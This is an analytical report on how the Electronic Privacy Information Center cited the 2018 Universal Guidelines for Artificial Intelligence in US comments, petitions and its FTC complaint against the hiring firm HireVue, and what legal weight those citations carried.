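# EPIC's use of the Universal Guidelines for AI in US advocacy and complaints

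## What are the Universal Guidelines, and what legal weight can they carry in the United States?

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence are twelve non-binding principles for the design and use of AI systems. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society organisations, published them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre that has worked on privacy and civil liberties in Washington since 1994, set up the coalition in 1996. Think Digital Partners (2018) reported that the coalition described its purpose as promoting public participation in decisions about the future of the internet. EPIC has since cited the Guidelines, which it abbreviates to UGAI, in comments, complaints and petitions to US authorities. How much those citations can achieve depends on what kind of document the Guidelines are and what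 US law lets an agency do with it.

### The twelve principles

The full text, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), runs to fewer than 500 words. It places the main responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems. In short form, the principles are:

1. Transparency: people have a right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors, logic and techniques.
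2. Human determination: people have a right to a final decision by a person.
3. Identification: the public must know which institution is responsible for a system.
4. Fairness: no unfair bias and no impermissible discrimination.
5. Assessment and accountability: institutions must evaluate a system before deploying it, and answer for its decisions.
6. Accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions.
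7. Data quality: institutions must establish where data came from and assure its quality and relevance.
8. Public safety: institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and add safety controls.
9. Cybersecurity: institutions must secure systems against attack.
10. No secret profiling systems.
11. No "unitary scoring": no national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents.
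12. Termination: an institution must shut a system down if human control is no longer possible.

Single sentences like these leave a lot open. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) is a companion text meant to fill some of the gaps. In it, the coalition limited the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights and declined to define AI beyond assuming that it involves some degree of automated decision-making.

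On transparency, the memorandum cites existing privacy laws, including the US Privacy Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The main concern is a person's right to know why a decision went against them. The coalition concedes that an individual may not be able to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but holds that institutions must still ensure that an explanation is possible. So a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse, though it might satisfy the principle with an explanation that only an expert could follow.

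The memorandum narrows the human determination principle more noticeably. The principle gives people an unqualified right to a final decision made by a person. In the memorandum, the coalition accepts that nobody can insert a human decision before each move of a driverless car, and reads the principle as a duty to have a person assess the outcome when an automated system fails. It is unclear whether that narrower duty covers only cases like the car or every automated decision. If it covers every decision, a rejected job applicant might get human review only after showing that the system had failed.

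The memorandum sets a stricter assessment duty than the principle. The Guidelines call for an "adequate evaluation" of purpose, benefits and risks before deployment. Under the memorandum, the duty continues through deployment, and the central purpose of an assessment is to decide whether the system should exist at all. If an assessment reveals substantial risks, the project "should not move forward". The coalition set no threshold for "substantial" and did not explain how a large benefit would affect the decision, although the principle includes benefits in the evaluation.

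The termination obligation has no exceptions. Systems must remain under human control, and an institution must terminate any system that humans can no longer control. But the Guidelines provide no test for loss of control and no procedure for establishing it.

Two other concessions bear on US enforcement. The coalition admits that there is "no simple answer" to what counts as unfair, because the evaluation often depends on context. It also limited the scoring ban, principle 11, to governments, reasoning that competition and regulation could conceivably restrain private scores. Principle 11 is therefore largely inapplicable before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which oversees companies.

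### Who wrote the Guidelines and who adopted them

EPIC's part in the drafting is easy to document. Its web server hosts The Public Voice's draft *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which is dated 9 October 2018 and gives a Public Voice address for comments. In the two weeks before release, the drafters weakened some parts of the text and strengthened others. They removed a rule against using data beyond the purpose for which it was collected, and narrowed a ban on "bias" to a ban on "unfair bias". They also added a duty to evaluate a system before deployment.

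Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president at the time, "helped draft" the Guidelines, according to his Columbia Business School profile. Allied groups gave him or EPIC more credit. The Michael Dukakis Institute wrote in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) that Rotenberg had published them, and Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group that signed them, called them "EPIC's Universal Guidelines".

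When introducing the Guidelines, EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, filed with the FTC in 2020, and its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) to the White House science office credit The Public Voice and do not mention EPIC's own role in the drafting. Advocacy groups often write model rules, and there is nothing improper in that, but an official reading these filings could easily miss EPIC's connection to the Guidelines.

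EPIC has also given two accounts of where the Guidelines came from. In the petition and the 2022 comments, EPIC writes that they "were set out at the 2018 Public Voice meeting" in Brussels. On its web page for *In re HireVue*, its 2019 complaint against the hiring company HireVue, EPIC writes that they "were set out at" the 2018 meeting of the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. The second account suggests a much more authoritative origin, because that conference is the annual gathering of the world's privacy regulators.

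The first is accurate. Before the event, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* placed the release at a Public Voice symposium that "precedes" the commissioners' annual meeting. The programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), shows a three-hour afternoon session at the Palais d'Egmont, open only to people registered for the conference. The conference organisers' website listed the session as "Organised by The Public Voice". It was a side event, and the commissioners did not issue the Guidelines, though the session was close enough to the conference that "announced at" is defensible as loose usage.

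The commissioners did not adopt the Universal Guidelines either. On the same day, their closed session adopted the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The French, Italian and EU data protection authorities wrote it, and fourteen others co-sponsored it. It contains six principles and does not mention the Universal Guidelines. The conference, now called the Global Privacy Assembly, lists three other resolutions from that session, on e-learning platforms, the conference's census and collaboration by data protection authorities.

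The Declaration overlaps with the Guidelines on transparency, accountability and bias, but the commissioners were more cautious. They would guarantee a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions "where applicable", and otherwise a right to challenge the decision. They included no ban on unitary scoring and no duty to terminate a system. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the Guidelines at the symposium, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). His office also co-wrote the Declaration. His endorsement was the nearest thing the Guidelines had to official backing, but it did not commit the conference or any government.

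At release, EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations as signatories to the Guidelines. Two days later, EPIC (2018) reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations, and invited "experts from every discipline" to sign through an online form. EPIC (2019) announced that by 31 May 2019 the signatories included over 250 experts and 60 organisations from more than 40 countries, and EPIC was still giving much the same numbers in March 2022.

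Some of the 2018 endorsers carry authority, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the security expert Bruce Schneier. But there was little vetting. *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years (2018-2023)* (2023), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Rotenberg founded, lists EPIC itself among the endorsing organisations, along with "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk" of Fiji and "tsokebwank" of Nepal. Several individuals appear twice. One entry bears the name of Mexico's education ministry, but an entry on a sign-on form is not an act of government, so the list is no evidence that any state had accepted the principles. It is decent evidence that many specialists liked them.

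### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries endorsed them, including the United States. There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
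- accountability

These are also non-binding. Civil society had hoped to influence them. In October 2018, CSISAC, which represents civil society at the OECD, planned to propose the Universal Guidelines as a reference for OECD policy, according to CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

In its 2022 comments, EPIC described the Universal Guidelines and the OECD principles as "largely aligning". They cover similar subjects, but the Guidelines are stricter. The Guidelines give everyone a right to know the basis of a decision, while the OECD asks organisations to provide meaningful information "appropriate to the context". Human determination is a right in the Guidelines but only an example of a possible safeguard in the OECD text. The Guidelines also prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring, and the OECD's five principles include no comparable outright prohibitions.

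The Universal Guidelines were stricter than the OECD principles, but no government had endorsed them, while the US government had endorsed the OECD principles. EPIC's lawyers clearly saw the difference. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC's HireVue filing, calls the OECD principles "minimal standards" and the Universal Guidelines only "recommended standards".

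### What each kind of filing obliges an agency to do

EPIC has used the Guidelines in three kinds of filing, and none of them can force an agency to adopt anything.

A comment is a written answer to an agency's public request for views. In 2018, the coordination office for federal computing research asked whether to revise the national AI research plan, and said only that public input "will inform" the update (NITRD NCO, 2018). The government later posted EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) and noted on a cover page that the responses did not represent its own views. Comments on a proposed regulation carry more legal weight because the agency must consider them and explain the final rule. An agency has no such duty when it requests information about a strategy.

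A complaint asks the FTC to investigate a named company. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(b), the FTC brings a case when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law and a proceeding appears to it to be in the public interest. A letter from EPIC may supply the reason to believe, but the FTC decides whether these conditions are met. The subsection also uses the word "complaint", but for the FTC's own charging document. In a lawyers' account published by the National Law Review, the FTC undertakes an investigation once somebody has filed a complaint, but the statute does not support this.

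A petition for rulemaking asks an agency to write a general rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, gives interested persons the right to petition. An agency can deny a petition, but it must ordinarily give prompt notice of the denial and brief grounds for it. If the FTC proceeds with a trade rule, federal law requires it to publish the proposed text with reasons, take written submissions and offer an informal hearing. After these steps, it issues a final rule only "if appropriate".

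### The Section 5 tests

Both complaints and petitions to the FTC rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

Under the FTC's general test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. In the HireVue case, EPIC relied on a narrower test, under which a company deceives if it makes a claim without a "reasonable basis" for it. The Universal Guidelines add almost nothing to either test. A company that falsely advertised that it complied with them would be exposed to a deception claim, but only because the advertisement was false.

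Outside standards might count in deciding whether a practice is unfair, and for much of the twentieth century they could have counted heavily. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC listed three older criteria: whether a practice injures consumers, whether it violates established public policy, and whether it is unethical or unscrupulous. By then the Commission considered consumer injury the most important criterion and sufficient by itself for a finding of unfairness. It also wanted any policy it relied on heavily to come from formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution.

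Congress wrote a stricter version into law in 1994, as § 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if three conditions hold together:

- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

EPIC's use of AI principles depends on the sentence after that test, which says the Commission "may consider established public policies as evidence" alongside all the other evidence. The next sentence greatly limits this permission, because such considerations "may not serve as a primary basis for such determination". Since Congress wrote "a" rather than "the", policy cannot be a primary basis even alongside consumer injury. EPIC's HireVue page, by contrast, says the Commission "is expected to consider" established public policies, which turns a permission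 into something close to a duty.

Section 45(n) does not define "established public policies". On that page, EPIC claims the status for the OECD principles but not for the Universal Guidelines. Even the OECD claim is open to dispute, because Congress never enacted those principles, but the US has officially endorsed them. For the Guidelines, EPIC would have to argue that signatures had turned a civil society text, which it helped draft, into established policy, and that argument seems likely to fail.

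EPIC can more realistically use the Guidelines as a checklist for finding injuries that the statute recognises. Secrecy is the clearest example. A breach of the transparency principle is not itself unlawful, but people who cannot learn how a system judges them may have no reasonable way to avoid the harm it causes, and that is an element of the unfairness test. EPIC would still have to prove the harm with other evidence.

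## What did EPIC ask the White House, NIST and Congress to do with the Guidelines, and how did they respond?

EPIC began lobbying the White House on AI a few months before the Guidelines existed, and its first request was about procedure. On 10 May 2018 the White House held a summit on AI and American industry that excluded the public, and announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate policy across agencies. In a statement to the Senate that August, EPIC (2018) complained that the committee's charter identified only the "private sector" as a source of advice. It added that the summit's official report did not contain the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" or "fairness".

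On 4 July EPIC and its allies petitioned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the administration's work on AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Groups Not Happy With White House AI Summit, Want RFI* counted six organisations and more than 80 individuals behind the letter. They asked OSTP to issue a request for information, a notice inviting public comment. They also suggested six questions for it, including what harms AI might cause, whether existing law was adequate, and how companies and agencies could be more open about their use of AI. The request was to cover national AI policy as a whole, according to the letter's text in *White House OSTP Petition* (2018), a post by ACM SIGAI, a computing society's AI group.

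On 26 September, NITRD, the coordination office for federal computing research, issued a request, but on a narrower subject. In its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), it asked whether and how to revise the government's 2016 plan for AI research and development.

EPIC's *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a news page that runs to August 2021, calls the group's petition successful. That is half right, since EPIC got a consultation, but it covered research rather than national policy as EPIC had asked, and the petition may not have prompted it. The timing fits, and LexBlog's *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a lawyers' post, discussed the petition and the request for comments together. But OSTP had made a similar request in 2016, as the petition acknowledged, and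 may have intended to make another. EPIC had addressed the petition to Michael Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer. His letter introducing the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) traced the update to a direction from the administration in August 2018 and did not mention the petition.

The August statement to the Senate also listed the laws EPIC wanted. EPIC asked Congress to amend the E-Government Act so that agencies would have to assess the fairness of any new algorithmic tool that involves personal data. It also wanted the Privacy Act to let people request an explanation of a decision, and it wanted to stop agencies from withholding such tools as trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act. The Guidelines followed two months later, with twelve principles that partly overlapped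 with these requests but were much less specific and named no statute. EPIC could therefore easily attach them to a filing on almost any subject, but each agency had to work out what adopting them would involve.

### The comment on the research plan

EPIC filed its comment on 26 October 2018, three days after The Public Voice released the Guidelines. It asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, to "formally adopt" the Guidelines and to "promote and enforce" them across the funding, research and deployment of AI. At the end of the comment, EPIC asked only that NSF incorporate the Guidelines in the plan. A funder could plausibly write such principles into its grant conditions. It is harder to see how NSF could enforce them against a company that had already put a system on the market, and EPIC did not identify a power that would let it do so.

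The 2016 plan had seven strategies, and EPIC matched principles to each of them:

| Strategy in the research plan | Principles EPIC matched to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment in research | The Guidelines as a whole |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human determination |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | The Guidelines as a whole, especially fairness |
| 4. Safety and security | Assessment and accountability, public safety, cybersecurity, termination |
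| 5. Shared datasets and testing environments | Transparency, fairness, accuracy, data quality |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Fairness, assessment and accountability, accuracy, data quality |
| 7. Research workforce | Transparency, human determination, fairness, termination |

EPIC found no specific place in the research plan for the identification principle or for the bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring. The bans limit what institutions may do, so they probably did not belong in a research plan.

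Some of the matches worked well. Under benchmarks, EPIC asked for standards for showing that a system is valid for the population it will serve, since a model built on data about young American adults is unlikely to work for elderly people in Africa. Under safety, it asked for research on tools to determine "loss of autonomy", apparently meaning loss of human control. The termination principle badly needs such a test, and a research programme could reasonably be asked to devise one.

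The Guidelines applied less directly to human-AI collaboration. In the plan, AI might work alongside a person, take over when the person is overloaded, or do the job in the person's place. EPIC argued that people remain responsible for the consequences in all three cases, and that the right to a final human decision ensures this. It also presented the right as a form of redress. If data brokers trade incorrect information about someone, that person may lose a job, credit or affordable health insurance, and needs a person who can correct the result. EPIC acknowledged, as the explanatory memorandum does, that nobody can review an automated process at every stage, so the duty of human review arises when a system fails.

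The plan was mainly concerned with the operator who works with the machine, while EPIC was concerned with the person affected by its decisions, who may never see it. A bank could design an excellent screen for its loan officers and still leave a rejected applicant with nobody to appeal to. In the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council kept the three arrangements and recommended intuitive interfaces, informed operators, trained operators and flexible automation, none of which gives the applicant a right to a human decision.

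EPIC stretched the termination principle much further. Strategy 7 was about the workforce needed for AI research, but EPIC wrote about how employers use AI to hire, assess, pay and dismiss staff. It said the obligation to terminate applies there to systems that an assessment has found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". The principle requires termination only when human control is no longer possible. A biased hiring tool is usually within human control, because the employer can switch it off. In EPIC's own example, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women.

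EPIC may well be right that an employer should stop using such a tool, but the fairness and accuracy principles would support that conclusion better, as would the memorandum's rule that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead. The comment also widened the transparency principle, adding "data" and "human agents" to the factors, logic and techniques that a person has a right to know. An official adopting the Guidelines would have had to choose between the published text and EPIC's broader reading.

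### The 2019 research plan

The Council published the updated plan in June 2019. It reported nearly 50 responses and listed fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency among their common themes. But it described the plan as "by design, solely concerned" with research priorities, and said that the plan did not recommend policy or regulatory action. Most of what EPIC had asked for was therefore outside the plan's scope.

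The plan's ethics strategy does not mention the Guidelines, though it does say that the OECD and the G7 innovation ministers have encouraged research to increase trust in AI. It treats fairness and transparency mostly as engineering problems. The Council wanted AI systems to incorporate ethical and legal concerns through "technical mechanisms", and cited a Defense Department programme on explainable AI and a joint NSF and Amazon scheme to fund research on fairness. Such research might make it easier to honour a right to an explanation, but it does not give anyone that right.

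In its news item on the plan, EPIC recalled its own recommendation and then quoted a line about designing AI to be "inherently just, fair, transparent, and accountable". That line almost certainly predates the Guidelines, so it is not good evidence of their influence. It is outside the passages that the Council marked as 2019 updates, and it belongs to a theme that the Council credits to the 2016 plan.

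An internal government summary gives a better idea of how officials read EPIC's comment. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* comes from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body that Congress created in 2018, and EPIC obtained it under freedom of information law. It covers 42 respondents. EPIC's entry has five points:

- eliminate algorithmic bias
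- prioritise accurate, transparent and accountable systems
- maintain human review and authority over AI
- require termination when humans can no longer control a system
- increase data quality

The summary includes human determination and termination but records them as EPIC's opinions, without naming the Guidelines they came from. It also leaves out the broad reading of termination and is imprecise about bias. EPIC had written that all automated systems reflect bias and that the question is whether the bias is unfair, which is not a call to eliminate it.

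The summary refers to the June 2019 plan as already issued, so the plan cannot have been based on this version. The summary still makes it hard to credit EPIC with the plan's language on fairness and transparency, because it lists nine respondents, including Microsoft, under algorithmic bias and four under transparency. The Association for Computing Machinery asked for explanations, redress, audits and records of where data came from, based on its own principles. The plan would probably have read much the same if EPIC had not commented.

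### NIST's standards plan

By the time EPIC wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was seeking views on AI standards, in May 2019, the United States had endorsed the OECD AI Principles, and EPIC adjusted its request. It asked NIST to begin implementing the OECD principles and then to go further by adopting the Guidelines. This was sensible because the first request only held the government to principles it had already endorsed, and it did not depend on the second.

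NIST published its standards plan that August. EPIC quoted its advice that people who develop AI standards should act consistently with "U.S. government policies and principles", including those on ethics and privacy. The OECD principles could arguably qualify under that phrase, but the Guidelines could not. NIST's main recommendations, as EPIC reported them, were:

- more expertise on standards within agencies
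- support for public and private work on standards
- practical standards for trustworthy AI
- international engagement

EPIC did not claim that NIST had taken up either framework.

### The White House budget office

In August 2019 EPIC recommended the same two frameworks to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had asked what federal data to open up for AI research. EPIC (2019) announced that it and more than two dozen legal scholars and technical experts supported releasing non-identifying data but warned against using data that identifies people. EPIC also encouraged agencies to comply with the OECD principles and the Guidelines, saying that both emphasise privacy in AI research.

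The Guidelines are an odd authority for this, since none of the twelve principles mentions privacy or research. The drafters cut a rule on reusing data before release that would have covered this case exactly. EPIC had a stronger argument when it pointed out that agencies already have legal duties to protect personal information.

EPIC's best case for having influenced the White House is the draft guidance OMB published in January 2020 on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. EPIC wrote that the guidance followed from the OECD principles "as well as some of the Universal Guidelines", but did not say which ones. Kratsios had asked agencies to look for unlawful discrimination and to consider how to disclose that AI is in use and keep data secure. These requests slightly resemble the Guidelines, but disclosing the use of AI falls well short of explaining the basis of a decision, which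 the Guidelines call for. Senator Michael Bennet dismissed the guidance as "little more than gauzy generalities".

EPIC's formal comment in March 2020 also suggests that OMB had not drawn much from the Guidelines. EPIC asked OMB to prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring, require transparency in decisions about people, and extend the guidance to the government's own systems. It would probably not have asked for these measures if the draft had already included them.

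An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020 partly matched the last of those requests. According to EPIC, the order required certain federal AI systems to be lawful, accurate, understandable, transparent and accountable, among other things, and required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. It exempted defence and national security systems and common commercial products. EPIC did not claim credit for the order, and its account of the order's principles includes neither of the two bans.

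### Congress and Massachusetts

EPIC could ask more of Congress, which can turn principles into law. In December 2018 EPIC proposed the Guidelines to the House Armed Services Committee as the basis for AI legislation, and urged the committee to ensure public input on AI policy. EPIC repeated the proposal to a House committee in March 2019, before a hearing on diversity in the technology industry. In January 2020 it urged the Senate to implement the OECD principles and adopt the Guidelines.

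Representatives Brenda Lawrence and Ro Khanna introduced a resolution in February 2019 that called for ethical guidelines for AI. EPIC listed the resolution's principles as transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, public engagement, education and safety, which are the most common items in any set of AI principles. EPIC said only that it had proposed "similar principles". Its list does not include a right to a human decision, a duty to terminate or a ban on secret profiling, and a resolution of this kind creates no legal duties.

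In May 2021, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Doris Matsui introduced a stronger bill, which would have prohibited discrimination by online platforms' algorithms and required platforms to keep records for the FTC to review. EPIC endorsed the bill and mentioned that it had urged governments to follow the Guidelines, but did not attribute any of the bill's provisions to them. In its news items from February 2019 to August 2021, EPIC did not report that any federal bill had adopted the Guidelines. Congress did pass the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which created an office to coordinate federal AI activities, conduct outreach and promote "early adoption" of the technology.

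In October 2019, EPIC wrote to a Massachusetts legislative committee in support of a bill for a commission to study automated decision-making by state agencies (EPIC, 2019). It proposed that the commission publish a complete survey of the systems in use, hold open meetings and have access to source code, regardless of who wrote it. It also wanted the commission to have a broader and more diverse membership. Several of these proposals reflected experience elsewhere. A New York City task force had struggled because its mandate was vague and it had no power to examine systems directly, and Alabama already required a diverse commission. Two of the questions EPIC wanted the commission to study come almost word for word from the July 2018 petition.

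EPIC presents the Guidelines near the end of its statement as the basis for further legislation, and includes them as an attachment. None of its amendments depends on them. Even with every amendment, the Massachusetts bill would have produced a study, and the principles would still have needed a separate law.

### Later filings without the Guidelines

EPIC was still citing the Guidelines to OSTP in 2022, but the ten-page comment on national AI strategy it sent OSTP in July 2023 does not mention them. EPIC instead quoted seven passages from OSTP's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, and listed more than two dozen recommendations from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk.

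The change makes sense because the Blueprint says people should know "how and why" an automated system determined an outcome that affects them. EPIC could ask for much the same transparency in OSTP's own words, without first persuading OSTP to accept an outside text. Staff changes may also have played a part, since Rotenberg, who helped draft the Guidelines and signed the 2018 comment, did not sign this one. But Ben Winters, who did sign it, had also signed the Massachusetts statement.

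The passages EPIC selected leave out the right to a final human decision. However, the 2023 comment is clearer than the 2018 one about faulty systems. EPIC wrote that systems which fail minimum standards of accuracy, safety and non-discrimination "must be prohibited", roughly the rule it had tried to derive from the termination principle.

In 2018 EPIC had wanted Congress to amend the E-Government Act, but it later argued that the existing Act could already cover AI. The Act requires agencies to assess privacy before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable information, and EPIC argued that OMB could add testing and reporting duties through its guidance. EPIC wrote that voluntary frameworks "are not sufficient, by themselves", which is also true of the Guidelines.

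When EPIC (2024) announced its comment on NIST's plans for further AI guidance, it relied on NIST's risk framework and EPIC's own report on generative AI. In September 2025, OSTP asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In October, EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* called on OSTP to withdraw the inquiry. It cited documented harms from chatbots, surveillance pricing and biased decisions, but did not cite the Guidelines. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) noted that Kratsios was by then OSTP's director. EPIC had addressed its 2018 petition to him, asking him to let the public comment on what AI policy the country needed.

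The following March, EPIC (2026) announced that it had joined 17 other organisations in a comment on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models. They asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage separate benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. The announcement does not mention the Guidelines.

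## How did EPIC use the Guidelines against HireVue, and what happened afterwards?

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that employers use to interview and test job applicants. In 2019 its automated assessments included video interviews and games. In a video interview, the applicant answered set questions in front of a webcam, and HireVue's algorithms turned the recording into estimates of traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). According to EPIC, HireVue said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, and that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score. Language made up the rest. Applicants did not see their scores.

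EPIC wrote that more than 700 employers relied on these assessments, and used that number to argue that applicants could not avoid HireVue. The number is probably too high. HireVue had about 700 customers in total, but The Washington Post reported that more than 100 used the AI assessments. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, reported that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring, while the rest had people review the videos. Still, the AI assessments had by then scored more than a million people.

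### The complaint of November 2019

EPIC filed its complaint with the FTC on 6 November 2019. It claimed that HireVue had deceived applicants about facial recognition, violated the OECD AI Principles, violated the Universal Guidelines, and treated applicants unfairly under Section 5.

EPIC based its deception claim on a broad FTC definition of facial recognition technology, not on the Guidelines. The definition includes software that merely detects the geometry of a face or analyses it to predict emotions. HireVue analysed facial expressions, but told applicants that it did not "use facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes". EPIC argued that the company had no reasonable basis for this denial.

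The last four words of the denial make EPIC's claim harder to prove. If they qualify the whole sentence, HireVue denied only that it used faces to identify people, and EPIC's claim did not depend on identification. If they qualify only the tracking of features, the first half is an unqualified denial, and false under the FTC's definition. An applicant could read it either way, and could easily have concluded that the software ignored faces. On its case page, EPIC quotes the denial only as far as "technology", which makes the deception look clearer than it was.

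EPIC also cited the FTC's July 2019 action against Facebook, but that is a weak precedent. The FTC had objected to what Facebook told users about their control over facial data, and Facebook was already bound by a 2011 consent order. EPIC did not point to any such order against HireVue.

EPIC alleged under the OECD principles that HireVue's assessments were not transparent, that applicants could not understand or meaningfully challenge them, and that nobody could hold HireVue accountable for whether the assessments worked properly. The Guidelines claim had six allegations, which fall under four of the twelve principles. The last column below shows where each might have helped with the statutory unfairness test, a connection EPIC mostly did not make.

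| Principle | What EPIC alleged | Where it could help under the unfairness test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | HireVue gives applicants no access to the training data, factors, logic or techniques behind an assessment | Applicants cannot reasonably avoid the harm |
| Fairness | HireVue has not established that its assessments are free of unfair bias and impermissible discrimination | Substantial injury |
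| Assessment and accountability | HireVue has not adequately evaluated whether the purpose, objectives and benefits outweigh the risks | Benefits do not outweigh the injury |
| Accuracy, reliability and validity | HireVue has not ensured any of the three (one allegation for each) | Substantial injury, and the lack of offsetting benefits |

Some of these allegations go further than the published principles. As in its 2018 comment, EPIC widened the transparency principle, this time to cover training data. It also treated the assessment principle as requiring the benefits to outweigh the risks, which the text does not say.

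EPIC did not invoke the right to a final human decision, perhaps because employers made the hiring decisions and HireVue only supplied the scores. It also left out the ban on secret profiling, which is surprising because the complaint repeatedly calls HireVue's algorithms secret.

For the unfairness claim, EPIC set out the statutory test element by element:

- **Injury:** HireVue harmed applicants' privacy by collecting and secretly analysing biometric data. It also harmed them financially, since many lost opportunities and had to spend money and effort looking for others.
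- **Avoidability:** Hundreds of employers used the assessments, and applicants could not opt out or meaningfully challenge them.
- **Benefits:** HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for the data or for its "unproven" algorithms, and employers had other ways to evaluate applicants.

HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, later disputed part of this, telling WIRED that some clients let candidates opt out of automated screening.

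EPIC asked the FTC to open an investigation and issue an injunction. According to Bloomberg Law, it wanted HireVue to stop scoring applicants until it made "substantial changes in business practices", and to publish its algorithm. In *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, Parker answered that HireVue had thousands of customised models and that publishing them would not be helpful. That answer is convenient for a vendor, but publication might have helped researchers more than rejected applicants, who would learn little from a model's code without knowing how it had scored their own interviews.

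### What the Guidelines added to the legal argument

The Guidelines added very little to EPIC's legal case. EPIC alleged a substantial injury that applicants could not avoid and that benefits did not outweigh, which is all the unfairness test requires. It described only the OECD principles as established public policy, and the statute gives no role to "recommended standards". EPIC also wrote that HireVue had violated "widely-adopted ethical standards", but ethics is not part of the statutory test.

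The Guidelines claim did contain important factual allegations, however. It is the only one of the four claims in which EPIC directly alleges that HireVue failed to ensure accuracy or prevent bias, and the unfairness claim needed both allegations. If 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be disappointed whatever method the employer uses, so a rejection does not by itself show that HireVue injured anyone. EPIC had to show that the software wrongly marked people down because it was inaccurate or biased. Those allegations belonged in the section on injury, but EPIC put them in the section on the Guidelines, where they mattered least in law.

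The allegations were also weak evidence. EPIC mostly alleged that HireVue "has not ensured" or "has not established" something, which does not show that a score was wrong. EPIC could hardly have done much better without access to the models. This was a fair reason to ask the FTC to investigate, but the FTC would have had to find the proof itself.

The unfairness claim had another problem that the Guidelines could not solve. The statute protects consumers, but a job applicant buys nothing from HireVue. EPIC described applicants as people "seeking to contract with" employers, apparently to make them look more like consumers.

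### The FTC's response

Bloomberg Law reported that an FTC spokeswoman confirmed the agency had received the complaint and declined to comment further. When EPIC (2021) announced HireVue's change of practice fourteen months later, it described the company as facing the complaint and mentioned no FTC action. EPIC's case page records none, and there is no public sign that the FTC has brought a case against HireVue since. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so officials may have made enquiries, but EPIC obtained neither the injunction nor the publication it had asked for.

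### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. SHRM dated the change to March 2020, about four months after the complaint. In December 2020 HireVue was still removing facial features from existing models as each came up for its annual review, so some applicants were probably still getting scores based partly on their faces.

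HireVue's stated reason was that language processing had improved so much that analyzing faces no longer added significant value. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote in the post *Industry leadership* that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. She told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for roles with a lot of customer contact.

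These figures are hard to reconcile with the 10% to 30% of a score that HireVue had earlier attributed to facial expressions. The two measures are different, and they could both be right if facial expressions mostly repeated what the model could already learn from the words. Zuloaga said that expressions and words often align. But if expressions added so little, HireVue had been collecting sensitive data for almost no gain in accuracy, which is close to EPIC's allegation that the company had shown no legitimate purpose for the data.

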